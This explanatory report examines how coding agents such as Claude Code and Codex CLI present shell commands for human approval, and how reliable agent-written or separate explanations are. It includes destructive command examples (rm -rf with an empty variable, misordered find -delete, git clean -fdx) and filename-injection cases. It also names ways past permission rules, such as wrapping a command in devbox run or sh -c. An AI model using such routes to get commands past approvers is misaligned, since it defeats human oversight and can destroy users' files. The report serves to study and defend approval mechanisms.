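# How reliable are machine-written explanations of shell commands for the people who approve them?

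## What does a person see when asked to approve a shell command?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model carries out software tasks on someone's computer. The model reads and edits files and proposes commands for the computer to run. Some commands can delete or overwrite work, so many agents ask a person before running one. The person who decides is the *approver*, and the dialog that shows the command and waits for an answer is the *approval prompt*. The prompt often includes an *explanation*, a short machine-written description of the command in plain language. An approver who can't read the command has to rely mostly on the explanation.

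### How a command line works

A shell is a program that takes typed commands and starts other programs in response. The most popular one on Unix systems is Bash, according to INRAE's *CLI basics*, a beginners' tutorial. A simple command looks like this:

`ls -lh reports`

The first word of `ls -lh reports` names the program, `ls`, which lists files. The options come next and change how the program behaves. `-lh` combines two of them, `-l` and `-h`. `-l` gives a long listing, and Stanford GSB DARC's *Deleting Files and Directories* explains that `-h` shows file sizes in KB or MB instead of raw bytes. The last word, `reports`, is an argument that specifies which folder to list.

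Commands can also be combined. A pipe, written `|`, feeds the output of one program into the next, so `ls reports | wc -l` counts the lines in the listing. A redirection, written `>`, sends output into a file. `&&` and `;` put several commands on one line, so one approval can start several programs.

Before the shell starts any of them, it rewrites the line. It swaps each variable (a name with a dollar sign in front) for the value stored under that name, and each wildcard (usually `*`, which stands for any run of characters) for the names of the files that match. This rewriting is called expansion, and it is where a harmless-looking line can go wrong. Suppose an agent proposes:

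`rm -rf $OLD/*`

In the command `rm -rf $OLD/*`, `rm` removes files, `-r` includes folders and their contents, and `-f` turns off confirmation prompts. If the variable `OLD` holds the word `archive`, the shell turns the argument into `archive/*`, replaces that pattern with the names of the visible files in the folder, and passes those names to `rm`. If `OLD` has no value, the argument becomes `/*`, which matches everything at the top of the disk, and `rm` starts deleting whatever the user has permission to delete.

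A space in a variable's value causes a different kind of damage. *Shell Expansions*, a page of GNU's official Bash manual, gives the order of operations: the shell fills in variables, then splits the result into words, then expands filenames. So if `OLD` holds `old logs`, the shell splits the value at the space, and `rm` targets something called `old` and the contents of a folder called `logs`, leaving the folder `old logs` untouched.

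The approval prompt shows the command as the model wrote it, not the expanded version, because the shell expands the command only after the person approves it. The course notes *order of processing* tell students that the command the shell executes "may differ quite a bit" from what they typed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally runs `find`, a file-search program, without asking for approval. But Anthropic's permissions documentation lists an exception for `find` with an unquoted wildcard, because the wildcard could expand to an option such as `-delete` if the folder contains a file with that name.

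Deletion in a shell is more final than most computer users expect. Pawsey's *Removing Files and Directories* explains that there is no trash bin. The system unlinks the file so that it can reuse the disk space, and recovery tools may or may not find anything afterwards. Kenlon's *Remove files and folders in the Linux terminal* describes add-on commands that move files to the desktop's Trash folder, but a user has to install them first. Overwriting is just as final and easier to miss. For example, `sort names.txt > names.txt` erases the list it appears to sort, because the shell empties `names.txt` for the output before `sort` reads it.

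An agent's own undo feature may not help either. Claude Code keeps checkpoints that a user can rewind to, but Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, warns that they don't track files changed only by shell commands.

A *destructive effect* is a deletion, an overwrite or any other change that nobody can readily undo. The same command can have a destructive effect in one project and be only a nuisance in another. If Git, the usual version-control system, has a copy of a deleted file, the owner can restore it in a minute, but otherwise the file may be lost.

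### One approval prompt, line by line

Anthropic's permissions documentation shows a complete approval prompt from a Claude Code session in Manual mode, where most commands need approval. The command awaiting approval is `npm test`. npm is a package manager for JavaScript projects, and `npm test` runs whatever script the project has named "test".

| On the screen | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
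| "Bash command" (the title) | Claude Code |
| "Run the test suite" | the model |
| `npm test` | the model |
| "This command requires approval" | Claude Code |
| "Do you want to proceed?", with four answers | Claude Code, which builds one answer out of the model's command |
| Keys for cancelling and amending | Claude Code |

The model writes both the Bash command and any description of it before Claude Code begins to process the request, according to Anthropic's reference for hooks, which are scripts that users attach to Claude Code to inspect or block its actions. The command goes in a field called `command`. An optional field, `description`, holds an account of what the command does, and the reference gives "Run test suite" as an example.

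The model writes both the command and its description, the two most informative lines on the screen, but only the command affects what runs. If the description were missing or untrue, the shell would do exactly the same thing. The approver can't learn this from the prompt's wording.

Claude Code itself writes the line "This command requires approval", which explains little. In Manual mode, it asks for approval when a command is outside a built-in set of read-only commands and none of the user's rules allow it. This covers most of what an agent does, so the prompt doesn't mean that Claude Code has found anything suspicious in `npm test`. A hook can supply a better reason, because when it asks for confirmation, the prompt shows the reason its author wrote and a label for where the hook came from.

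The approver can choose from four answers, including a plain "Yes", which runs the command once, and "No", which refuses it. When choosing "No", the approver can press Tab to attach a comment, which the model receives as the reason for the refusal.

The second answer, "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", approves much more than the explanation describes. Claude Code saves it as a rule for the whole repository and applies it in later sessions. The star matches any text after `npm test`, so the approver has read a description of one command but allowed many others to run without a prompt. As a precaution, Claude Code offers this kind of answer only when the prompt can show everything the answer would allow, and for a line made of several commands it saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval. But the prompt shows what would be allowed as a pattern, and the description still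 covers only the current command.

The remaining answer, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", takes the approver out of most later decisions. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews actions in the person's place, and a model in that role is called an *automated approver*. Soldani reports that, since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has set them not to. Because of auto mode and the read-only commands that never prompt, the person at the keyboard sees only part of what the agent runs.

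### Where an explanation comes from

"Run the test suite" is an *agent-written description*, meaning that the model that proposed the command also explained it and sent the two together. In an older version of Claude Code's type definitions, which specify what the model should put in each field, Anthropic asks for a clear and concise description of five to ten words in the active voice. The four examples include "List files in current directory" for `ls` and "Create directory 'foo'" for `mkdir foo`. The other two are for `git status` and `npm install`. None of the four commands deletes anything, and the instruction doesn't require the model to mention risks.

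Including an agent-written description seems to be a product decision. Anthropic's *bash tool*, a page for developers who build their own agents on Claude, lists `command` and `restart` among the inputs the model sets, but no equivalent of Claude Code's `description` field. Developers who want to show a description next to the command have to get it another way.

An explanation can also come from a *rule-based explainer*, a program that parses the command and looks up each part in documentation, without using a language model. Given `rm -r build`, it would find the entries for `rm` and `-r` and print them side by side. The agent's account of its own purpose can't influence this explanation, but the explanation also doesn't include why the command is being run or what is in `build`.

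A *separate explainer* is a model, or a model call, other than the one that proposed the command. Soldani writes that on some of Claude Code's prompts, the approver can press Ctrl+E for an explanation of the command and its risk, and the command does not run in the meantime. The agent-written description is shown from the start, so an approver in a hurry will read only that description.

### What it means for an explanation to be reliable

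Soldani suggests five questions to ask before approving a command. Which files, account or host does the command touch? Is the target spelled out, or does it depend on a broad wildcard? Can the operation be reversed? Could it print a password or key? Could a read-only command get the same information first? He counts natural-language descriptions among Claude Code's protections, but says none of the protections removes the need to ask these questions.

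An explanation is therefore reliable to the extent that its readers correctly understand what change the command will make and to what. Of Soldani's questions, the first three bear on destructive effects, and five to ten words leave little room to answer them.

Take `rm -r build`, which deletes the folder `build` and everything in it. An explanation can fail the approver in several ways.

The explanation "Prepares for a fresh build" may be true, but it doesn't mention that the command will delete anything. This is an *omission*, meaning that the explanation leaves out one of the command's effects.

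Describing an `rm` command as "moves the build folder to the trash" is a *misstatement*, a false claim about a command's effect, target or extent. `rm` deletes the folder without moving it to the trash, so an approver who believes the description will wrongly think the folder can be restored from there.

"Deletes compiled files that the next build will recreate" is right about the command, since `rm -r` does delete. But if someone on this project keeps the only copy of hand-written packaging scripts in `build`, the explanation is wrong about the target. This is also a misstatement, but a much harder one to catch. An approver who knows `rm` can tell that the trash explanation is false just by reading the command. To know what is in the folder, the approver has to look inside it, or the explainer has to have done so.

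A terse explanation can omit something important by leaving out only a few words. "Remove the build directory" could describe a command that deletes thousands of files, but it is equally true of `rmdir build`, which can't delete any because `rmdir` refuses to remove a directory that has anything in it, as Kenlon demonstrates. Adding "and everything in it" to the explanation of the first command would distinguish it from the second.

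Every short explanation leaves something out, but some omissions matter more than others because their consequences differ so much. "Run the test suite" doesn't mention the temporary files a test run may write, but nobody would want them listed. If all omissions counted equally, that explanation would probably be a failure.

Suppose an explanation of `ls -lh` wrongly claims that `-h` includes hidden files. The approver gets a listing with readable file sizes but no hidden files. This is briefly confusing, but nothing on the disk has changed, and running `ls` again with the right option fixes the mistake. If an explanation of `rm -r build` leaves out the deletion, the approver agrees to what sounds like routine cleanup. Running another command won't restore the deleted files, and the first sign of trouble may come days later, when somebody needs one of the packaging scripts that were in the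 directory.

An omission is also harder to notice than a false statement. The approver can check a false statement against the command, but to notice an omission they have to work out from the command what the explanation should have said, and someone who can do that has little need for the explanation. Errors that overstate the risk do less harm. If an explanation warns of a deletion that won't happen, the approver refuses the command needlessly or spends a minute checking it.

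A single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how safe an explainer is, because it counts all errors equally. If two explainers each describe a hundred commands, one might get a listing option wrong in ten of them while the other makes a single mistake, failing to mention a deletion. The second scores 99 percent and the first 90, but the second's mistake could lead someone to approve a command that deletes files they need.

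## How do rule-based explainers work, and where do they fail?

A rule-based explainer builds its explanation from documentation that people have already written. On Unix systems, much of that documentation is in manual pages, which a user opens by typing `man` and the name of a program. For example, explainshell, an open-source website by Idan Kamara, looks up each part of a command line that the user pastes in. According to LinuxLinks' *explainshell*, hovering over a part of the command highlights the matching extract from the manual.

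### How explainshell matches a command to its manual

explainshell does most of its work before anyone submits a command. It collects manual pages from public archives, picks out the passages that describe options, and stores them in a database. A separate table links the names of commands and subcommands to pages, so `git commit` leads to the page on committing.

explainshell's README lists the steps that follow when a user submits a command. Take this one:

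`ls -l reports | wc -l`

explainshell first parses the line into a syntax tree, a diagram of which words belong together. The tree for this line has two commands joined by a pipe. The program then visits the parts of the tree in turn. The pipe belongs to the shell, so it gets an explanation of its own. For each command, explainshell checks whether it knows the program and then tries to match the remaining words to that program's options. Finally it sends the matches to the web page.

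The tree matters because `-l` appears twice in this line with different meanings. It makes `ls` print a long listing and `wc` count lines. A tool that looked up `-l` without working out which program it belonged to would explain one of them incorrectly.

The hardest part is finding the option descriptions, because manual pages don't share one layout. *Ever wanted man pages that actually help?* (Schöler, 2016) quotes explainshell's description of itself at the time, which said the site held 29,761 manual pages, extracted their options with "a lot of heuristics", and had "errors here and there". An earlier version of explainshell's README describes two ways of extracting options. One reads the formatting codes in the page and "struggles with some manpage formats". The other, which the README calls more accurate, gives the page to a language model.

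The model returns line numbers, and explainshell copies those lines from the manual page as the explanation, which is why the README calls hallucinations "structurally impossible". That is right about the wording, but the model could still return the wrong lines or overlook an option. The user would then see manual text about something else, or no text. The model runs in advance, so explainshell still answers each query by parsing and lookup alone.

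To catch code changes that break the extraction, the developers run it on a small set of pages, 12 by default, before and after each change. This test doesn't measure how often users get the right text for a command or how often they understand it.

### Examples and warnings instead of definitions

tldr pages, a collection of "collaborative cheatsheets", started from a complaint about manuals. The tldr pages README points out that the first option in the manual page for `tar`, an archiving program, sets a block size for tape drives, which few people need. Volunteers write short pages of practical examples instead, and typing `tldr tar` brings up the page for `tar`.

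The examples in tldr are whole commands, so their descriptions can cover what the parts do together, which explainshell has no step for. But tldr only looks up the program's name and never examines the command awaiting approval. If an agent proposes a combination of options that isn't on the page, the approver has to find the closest example and judge whether the differences matter.

ShellCheck checks shell code against a list of known mistakes. One of its warnings covers commands like `rm -rf $OLD/*`, the earlier example of a deletion that goes wrong when a variable is empty. The warning concerns how the parts of the command interact, and an approver could act on it directly. But ShellCheck isn't meant to describe ordinary commands. `rm -rf reports` is good shell code, so ShellCheck would give no warning, and the approver wouldn't learn from it that the command deletes a folder.

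### A wrong command with correct explanations

Suppose an agent wants to clear out `.o` files, the intermediate output of a compiler, from a folder called `build`. The next build will recreate them, so deleting them is harmless. The agent proposes:

`find build -delete -name '*.o'`

A rule-based explainer can correctly describe each part of `find build -delete -name '*.o'`. `find build` searches the folder and everything below it, `-delete` deletes files or directories, and `-name '*.o'` checks whether a name ends in `.o`. The full command deletes `build` and everything in it, because `-delete` runs before the name check, but most readers of these descriptions would conclude that it deletes only the `.o` files.

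`find` treats the words after the folder as a logical expression, which it evaluates from left to right for each file. `-name` is a test that returns true or false. `-delete` is an action that removes the file and returns true if the removal worked. Unless the command specifies another operator, `find` joins neighbouring items with "and", so it stops at the first item that returns false. A test can therefore prevent a deletion only if it comes before `-delete`.

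Here is what the two possible orders do to a `build` folder that contains one compiler file and one file of notes:

| Item | `find build -delete -name '*.o'` | `find build -name '*.o' -delete` |
|---|---|---|
| `build/main.o` | Deleted, then its name is checked | Name matches, so deleted |
| `build/notes.txt` | Deleted, then its name is checked | Name doesn't match, so kept |
| `build` | Deleted, then its name is checked | Name doesn't match, so kept |

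The command deletes the folder itself because `-delete` makes `find` process a folder's contents first, so the folder is empty when `find` reaches it. The programming tutorial site Baeldung ran a similar command on a folder called `test`, and `find` deleted the folder without printing an error message. `find` doesn't list the deleted files either, because `-delete` turns off its normal output.

`find` rearranges some expressions to run faster, but this doesn't fix the command because, according to the Arch Linux manual page, the rearranging preserves the overall effect.

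GNU (2024), which publishes the most common Linux version of `find`, works through the same mistake in its manual and predicts "an unpleasant surprise" for the user. In the entry for `-delete`, GNU also warns that putting it first makes `find` try to delete everything below the starting point. If explainshell copies the whole entry, the approver will see that warning.

But the approver would see the same warning beside the correct command, because the explainer shows it for `-delete` wherever the option appears in the line. The approver has to check the command to work out whether the warning applies. That is still better than an agent-written description such as "Delete object files in build", which wouldn't indicate that the order matters.

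In 2022 a user who had lost files through this mistake complained to the developers of `find` and asked for a safeguard. Voelker (2022), who helps maintain `find`, replied in *Docs for find -delete out of sync* that he always tests what a command would delete before he lets it delete anything, and that he would add `-type f` to limit the command to ordinary files. In another message, he declined to remove `-delete` because many administrators and scripts depend on it.

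Putting the tests first isn't always enough. The `-prune` action normally stops `find` from entering a folder, so this command looks as if it spares everything in `dirname/foo`:

`find dirname -path dirname/foo -prune -o -delete`

A `find` command that uses `-prune` to skip `dirname/foo` still deletes the files in that folder if it also uses `-delete`. This is because `-delete` makes `find` process a folder's contents before the folder itself, so `-prune` takes effect too late. Even a careful trial run can miss this. If the user replaces `-delete` with `-print` to list the files, `find` returns to its normal order, `-prune` works, and the files in `dirname/foo` don't appear on the list. GNU therefore advises adding `-depth`, which forces the contents-first order, to the trial run.

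### When the manual doesn't have the answer

The `find` example assumes that the explainer has the right manual page, but it may not. Linux Commando (2015) recommended explainshell but noted that its pages came from Ubuntu, so it had nothing on `yum`, which installs software on Red Hat systems. explainshell has since added other archives. But no public archive will cover a script written for one project, and coding agents run such scripts all the time. Every kind of explainer has trouble with what happens inside them.

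If a command has a manual page, the page may describe a different version of the command. According to a 2024 copy of explainshell's documentation kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the site's manual pages were outdated and nobody had active plans to fix the process for updating them. The developers have since rebuilt that process, and users can now specify a Linux distribution and release in a query, which helps if the approver knows which one the agent is using.

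The manual entry for `find -delete` has changed. The older text in *Bash bits find has a delete option* begins "Delete files" and doesn't mention directories in that sentence. Metzler and Voelker (2022), in *doc: improve description of 'find -delete'*, revised the manual to state that the option can also remove empty directories. An explainer that faithfully copied the older page would omit this.

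Rule-based explainers can also fail on aliases, which are names that users define to stand for longer commands. If someone has set up `tidy` to run `rm -r build`, an explainer that uses only the command line has only the word `tidy` to look up. It may find nothing. Worse, it may find the manual page for an unrelated program called `tidy` and give the approver an accurate description of a program that isn't going to run.

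Many commands also depend on values that nobody can read from the line. The previous section's example of an empty variable is one case. GNU gives a stranger one, in a command meant to clean up files that begin with `#` and that nobody has opened for over a week:

`find / -name '#*' -atime +7 -print | xargs rm`

Here `find` prints the names of the files, and `xargs` passes them to `rm`. But `xargs` treats a line break as the end of a name, and Unix allows line breaks inside file names. If someone created a file whose name was `#`, a line break and then `vmunix`, `xargs` would read two names, and `rm` would delete any file called `vmunix` in the folder where the command was running. GNU warns that if the system ran this cleanup automatically every day, any user could remove any file on the machine. An explanation could describe all three programs correctly and still omit this risk.

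Finally, some programs accept code as an ordinary argument. In `sh -c "rm -r build"`, the text in quotes is a command for a second shell. A parser that processes only the outer command will find `sh`, an option and a string. To explain the deletion, it has to recognise that the string is code and parse it too. For `python -c`, it would need a Python parser.

Parsing the text again doesn't always help. GNU describes `find -exec sh -c "something {}" \;` as very dangerous because `find` replaces the braces with each file's name before the second shell reads the line. If someone has created a file named `foo; rm -rf $HOME`, the second shell treats `rm -rf $HOME` as a new command and may delete the user's home directory, even though that command wasn't in the line the approver saw.

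### Parsers that flag a command without explaining it

Claude Code also parses shell commands, but it does so to decide whether to show an approval prompt. This is easier than writing an explanation, because showing the prompt is a safe default. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code prompts the approver for any command it can't parse completely, even one that might only read files, and for any command longer than 10,000 characters, which exceeds what the parser handles. explainshell has no such default, so it can only leave a program it doesn't recognize unexplained, and an approver might take the gap to mean that there is nothing to worry about.

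Claude Code usually runs `find` without asking. The exceptions are the unquoted wildcards mentioned earlier and actions that delete files, write files or start other programs, such as `-delete` and `-exec`. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before running these actions even if the user has set a general rule that allows `find`.

Both versions of the command for clearing out `.o` files would therefore produce a prompt, so the wrong one wouldn't run unseen. But the check looks for `-delete` and ignores its position, so the approver still has to find the mistake.

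The check also doesn't account for how much a command deletes. A user can stop the prompts for a particular `find` command by writing a rule that contains its exact text, but only if the command has no `*` in it, because Claude Code reads a `*` in a rule as a wildcard and the rule could match other commands too. A user could therefore permanently approve `find build -delete`, which removes the entire folder, but would keep getting prompts for the narrower `find build -name '*.o' -delete`.

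The parser also misses some commands that are run by other programs. Claude Code treats `timeout 30 npm test` as `npm test` because `timeout` is on a built-in list of programs that start other programs. `devbox`, which runs commands in a project's own software environment, isn't on the list. If a user has allowed everything that begins with `devbox run`, Claude Code will also accept `devbox run rm -rf .`. A rule that blocks a program won't catch it inside `sh -c` either. For restrictions that have to hold, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach, however the command is written.

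### Accurate parts, missing whole

Because rule-based explainers copy their text from manuals, they can't invent an option that doesn't exist, and an approver can usually trace a mistake to a particular page or a bad match. Their explanations are also independent of the agent that proposed the command. If a model proposes the wrong `find` command because of an error about what `-delete` does, its own description will probably repeat the error, but the manual won't.

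An approver needs to know what the whole command will do, but these tools mostly explain one part at a time. For the wrong `find` command, all three definitions are true, yet the explanation omits that the command will delete `notes.txt`. The approver has to work that out, and the approvers who most need an explanation are the least likely to manage it. A language model with the same manual pages could write the missing sentence, though it could also get it wrong.

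A program can state the combined effect of a command's parts without a language model if somebody writes rules for that command. Linuxize's web-based *find command builder* tells users to put `-delete` after every test and explains in plain English what a time filter selects. If `-delete` comes before all the tests, a similar rule could warn approvers that the command will try to delete everything in the folder.

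That warning would catch `find build -delete -name '*.o'`. It would miss the `-prune` example, where `-delete` comes last and the files still disappear, so that case would need another rule. Each rule also covers only one program. Writing rules seems worthwhile for well-known commands that often destroy files, such as `rm`, `find` and `git clean`, because a small set could cover many of the dangerous cases. Rules will help little with the unfamiliar scripts and one-off combinations that agents also produce.

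## Who writes the explanation in today's coding agents, and from what information?

An agent-written description is shown with the command, while a separate explainer usually writes one only when the approver asks. The two descriptions are based on different information, which limits what each can include.

### A description sent with the command

In Claude Code, the agent writes the command descriptions that users see. For example, if a user asks it to fix a bug in how a website displays dates, the agent might open a few files, edit one and propose `npm test` with the description "Run the test suite".

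When the model writes that description, it can draw on the conversation, including the user's request, the project's standing instructions, the files the agent has opened and the output of its earlier commands. So the agent usually has a good basis for explaining a command's purpose. Another model given only `npm test` couldn't explain that the command is meant to check a fix to the dates.

The agent may have little information about what the command will do. For example, `npm test` runs a script defined in the file `package.json`. If the agent has read that file and the script resets a local database before testing, the explanation can mention the reset. If it hasn't, "Run the test suite" is a guess based on the script's name. The wording could be the same in both cases, and the approval prompt doesn't show whether the agent read the script.

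Even the conversation may be incomplete. In long sessions, Claude Code saves space by replacing earlier messages with a summary, a process called compaction. Soldani warns that this can remove an instruction the user gave only in conversation. Suppose the user said early in the session that `build` contains the only copy of some packaging scripts. If the summary omits this, the agent could propose `rm -r build` and describe it as removing compiled files, which a folder with that name normally contains.

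The model writes the command and the description in one step, so it can't inspect the disk between the two. A careful agent could list the contents of `build` in an earlier step and base the description on what it found, but the description field doesn't require this.

The description adds only a few words to output the model was already writing, and the approver can read it in a second or two. This makes it practical to show one on every prompt, provided it stays short. A full paragraph each time would use up most of the approver's attention on commands like `npm test`.

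Users can try to make the field more informative by adding to CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of each session. For example, a user could add a line telling the agent to name everything a command deletes. Soldani cautions that the model tries to follow this file but is not guaranteed to.

### An explanation on request

*Shell Command Explanation Option* (Moon, 2025) added an "Explain this command" choice to the approval prompt in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal. The change was merged on 17 April 2025, the day after the project's first commit.

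When an approver pressed `x`, Codex sent the command to the model and displayed the answer on the approval prompt, where the approver could still allow or refuse the command. Because Codex made a new call for this, the explainer was separate from the agent, even though both used the same model.

Moon describes sending the command to the model and doesn't mention sending the conversation or any files. A model given only `rm -r build` can correctly explain that the command deletes the folder and everything in it. Its explanation isn't influenced by the agent's plan or by any description the agent has given. But it can't explain the agent's reason for deleting the folder, and it has no more information than the agent about what is inside, and possibly less.

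A developer could send the explainer more information. Given the conversation, the explainer could compare the command with the user's request, although it would also have the agent's own account of what it was doing. Given the contents of `package.json`, it could explain what `npm test` runs. Each addition makes the call slower and more expensive, and somebody has to decide in advance which files matter.

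Moon expected the option to reduce the risk of approving harmful commands, but the tests he lists didn't measure whether the explanations were accurate or whether anyone refused a command because of one. They were manual checks that the explanation appeared correctly and that the approver could still answer afterwards. He also argued that using the agent's model would keep the explanations consistent in quality and style. This is true, but if the model misunderstands a command-line option, its explanations may consistently repeat the mistake.

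To get an on-demand explanation, the approver has to press a key, wait for the model and read a longer text than the description, all while the agent sits idle. Approvers do this only for commands they are unsure about. But someone who doesn't recognize that a command is dangerous, and has just read a reassuring description of it, has little reason to press `x`.

It is unclear whether the option still exists. Moon changed the TypeScript version of Codex CLI, which OpenAI now treats as legacy, and OpenAI maintains a Rust version instead. Someone would have had to build the explanation again for that version. heise online's *Security and performance* lists better support for sandboxing among the reasons for the switch, and Codex relies heavily on its sandbox. OpenAI says that by default the operating system blocks network access and typically confines the agent to the current workspace, and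 an approval policy determines when Codex has to stop and ask. These restrictions limit the damage an approver can do by misunderstanding a command, but they still leave the files in the workspace exposed, and most people keep their current work there.

### The removal of Ctrl+E from Claude Code

Claude Code used to offer both designs on the same prompt. The prompt always showed the description, and on prompts for Bash and PowerShell (Microsoft's shell), pressing Ctrl+E showed a longer explanation. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Customize keyboard shortcuts* listed the key as "Toggle permission explanation".

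Anthropic removed "the Ctrl+E command explanation" on 1 September 2026, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026), and its current keyboard documentation mentions the feature only for versions before 2.1.257. This is why the example prompt in the permissions documentation shows keys for cancelling and amending but none for an explanation. Soldani's handbook was right about Ctrl+E when it came out in August, but he still tells readers to use it in the revised edition, which he checked against a November version of Claude Code.

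Anthropic called the old feature "a model-generated explanation of the command", which leaves open whether the model also received the conversation. The feature also rated risk, and in January 2026 Anthropic changed it to stop flagging routine work such as `npm install` and test runs as medium risk.

That change shows how hard it is to rate a command from its text. Most test runs are harmless, and an explainer that warned about all of them would lead approvers to ignore its warnings. But `npm install` fetches other people's code, and a test run executes whatever the project's author put in the script. A low rating for `npm test` is reasonable for test runs in general, but the approver may take it as an assessment of this particular run.

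Anthropic doesn't give a reason for removing Ctrl+E. Six days earlier, it had added a tip to Bash prompts that points users to auto mode, along with the one-key answer that switches to it. The two changes may be unrelated, but an approver who is puzzled by a command no longer has a shortcut for getting an explanation and can now press one key to hand the decision to an automated approver.

An approver who doesn't understand a command can still refuse it and attach a question, such as "What will this delete?" According to Anthropic, the agent continues working after a refusal that comes with a comment, so it can answer and propose the command again. Attaching the question to "Yes" doesn't help, because Claude Code delivers that comment after the command has run. In VS Code, approvers can also collapse the prompt and read the conversation behind it, which may show them what the agent is trying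 to do.

Users can also install an explainer such as shzx, a small add-on that uses Claude Code's hooks to analyze the risk of each command. If it rates the risk as critical, it blocks the command and sends the analysis to the agent. Otherwise it adds the analysis to the approval prompt, so the approver gets a second account of the command without asking for one.

shzx can't intercept commands in Codex, so its documentation suggests a workaround. The user adds an instruction telling the agent to run each command through shzx before executing it, and to explain the risks to the user if the rating is high or critical. This is a much weaker arrangement. The agent may forget to run the check, and when it does run it, the user reads the agent's retelling of the analysis. An explanation that was supposed to be independent of the agent now depends on it twice.

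On-demand explanations haven't disappeared everywhere. WorkBuddy's *Custom Keybindings*, the documentation of another coding agent, lists Ctrl+E with the same label that Claude Code used.

### What an approver wants to know

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows a third kind of text: the reason a classifier paused the command. In *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complains of having to stop work, look up each part of an unfamiliar command elsewhere and then guess whether the whole thing does what they intended. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, agrees that the prompt doesn't help much, since it doesn't explain what the command does.

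A reason for pausing can also serve as an explanation, as in "This command deletes files." But a reason such as "this command needs network access" could be accurate and still leave the approver unaware of what will happen to their files.

The user asked for five things, and they require quite different information:

| What the user wants explained | What the explainer needs |
|---|---|
| Which programs run | The command |
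| What each option and path does | The command and its documentation |
| The order of the steps, and what each passes on | The command |
| Why the agent is suggesting it | The conversation |
| What success looks like, and what could go wrong | The working directory, the files involved and any scripts that the command runs |

A rule-based explainer, or a separate explainer that receives only the command, can attempt the first three questions. The agent can best answer the fourth. The last is the hardest and matters most for destructive effects. The user gives "wrong directory" as an example of what could go wrong, and an explainer can't tell from `rm -r build` alone that the agent is in the wrong directory.

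The staff reply suggests pasting the command into a separate chat, or asking the agent in Plan Mode to explain the commands it is going to run. These are manual versions of the two designs, since the separate chat has only the command and whatever the user adds, while the agent has the whole conversation. Both take effort, and the user notes that asking in chat is easy to overlook when the screen offers a choice between running the command and skipping it. The user proposes changes that include an "always explain for this session" setting, which would mean approvers don't have to decide whether to ask but would make every prompt longer.

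### Purpose and effect

Most of the difficulty with agent-written descriptions comes from the difference between a command's purpose (what the agent runs it to achieve) and its effect (what it changes).

Suppose a project won't compile, and the agent suspects that old compiled files are to blame. It proposes this command, with the description "Clean the build":

`git clean -fdx`

`git clean` deletes files that Git isn't tracking. `-f` confirms the deletion, `-d` includes folders, and `-x` includes files that the project has set Git to ignore. Projects usually set Git to ignore compiled files because anyone can regenerate them, so `-x` lets the agent delete them.

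But people also use the ignore list for files they don't want to share. Soldani's sample list for beginners includes `.env`, where programs often keep passwords, as well as private keys and a folder called `secrets`. In a project set up this way, `git clean -fdx` deletes all of them along with the compiled files. Git can't restore them because they were deliberately kept out of it.

"Clean the build" is a sincere and accurate description of the agent's purpose, but it omits the one effect the approver would have objected to, which is the loss of their passwords. An approver who asks whether the description is honest will conclude that it is and approve the command.

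An agent can also misdescribe a command by mistake. If it misinterprets `-x` as covering only compiled files, it might write "Delete compiled files only". Material the agent has read, such as a web page or a pull request comment, can distort the description too.

A separate explainer given only `git clean -fdx` would describe the effect better. It could write "Deletes every file Git isn't tracking, including ignored ones", and an approver who remembered the `.env` file would know to refuse. But the explainer can't name the file, because the name isn't in the command, so an approver who had forgotten about it or didn't know what Git ignores might not know to refuse.

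An approver still needs to know what the agent is trying to do to decide whether a command's effect is acceptable. Deleting every untracked file may be fine if the user has asked the agent to wipe the project and start over, but it is far too broad if the agent only needs to remove compiled files. The approver can see this only by comparing the purpose with the effect, which they can't do when the prompt shows one line of text.

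Claude Code's description field doesn't distinguish between a command's purpose and its effect. Anthropic's example "List files in current directory" describes an effect, while "Run test suite" is closer to a purpose, since the effect depends on the script. Both appear in the same place on the prompt, so the approver has to work out which they are reading. Separate labelled lines for the agent's purpose and what the command changes would at least make it obvious when the second was missing.

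For some actions, the program can supply the facts itself. In autumn 2026, Anthropic changed the prompt that Claude Code shows when it asks permission to edit the data behind an artifact (a web page that it has published for the user). The prompt now shows how many documents are involved and who can open the page. Claude Code can look up the number of documents, so the approver doesn't have to rely on the agent to report it.

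Shell commands are harder because there are so many of them and most have no safe way to preview their effects. `git clean` does have one. With `-n` in place of `-f`, it lists the files it would delete without deleting them. The agent could run `git clean -ndx` first, find `.env` on the list and mention it in the description, or choose a narrower command. A separate explainer could do the same if the program let it run commands, but it would then need rules about which commands it may run without asking.

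## How accurate are language-model explanations of commands in tests?

Researchers test an explainer by having it explain a set of commands and then marking the explanations. Marking is the hard part. Experts can judge whether each explanation is right, but this is slow, so most researchers have used a program that compares the explanation with a reference answer. The two methods often give different results for how good an explainer is.

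The tests described here use the model as a separate explainer. It gets the command and sometimes a passage from a manual, but no conversation, so the results don't apply directly to descriptions written by agents.

### The first comment generators

The earliest of these tools wrote explanations as code comments. *BashExplainer* (2022) introduced this task for Bash, to help developers who don't know the language well. It uses CodeBERT, a model trained on program code, to turn each command into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds similar commands in its training data and uses their comments to help write a new one.

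Borrowing from similar commands to explain a new one is risky in Bash, where one letter can reverse a command's meaning. `grep error log.txt` prints the lines that contain "error", and `grep -v error log.txt` prints all the other lines. *Bash-Commenter* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives `grep` and `grep -v` as an example of opposites that are hard for tools like BashExplainer to distinguish.

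Bash-Commenter is the newest of four such generators, after BashExplainer, Bash2Com and HBCom. There seem to be few others. *BashCoder-R1* (2026), a paper on writing Bash scripts, lists the same four in its survey of earlier work.

Yu and colleagues also tested the older tools by having 24 professionals with more than five years of Bash experience rate comments on 200 one-line commands, without telling them which tool had written each comment. The raters scored correctness from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as positive. BashExplainer got a positive rating for 55 percent of the commands, Bash2Com for 61.5 percent and HBCom for 66.5 percent. Even with HBCom, an approver would have received a poor explanation for about one command in three.

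### Raconteur, an explainer for security analysts

*RACONTEUR* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an explainer built for security analysts who investigate attacks. When a company's monitoring software flags a suspicious command, an analyst has to work out whether an intruder was behind it. An approver has a different problem, because the command usually comes from an agent that is meant to help.

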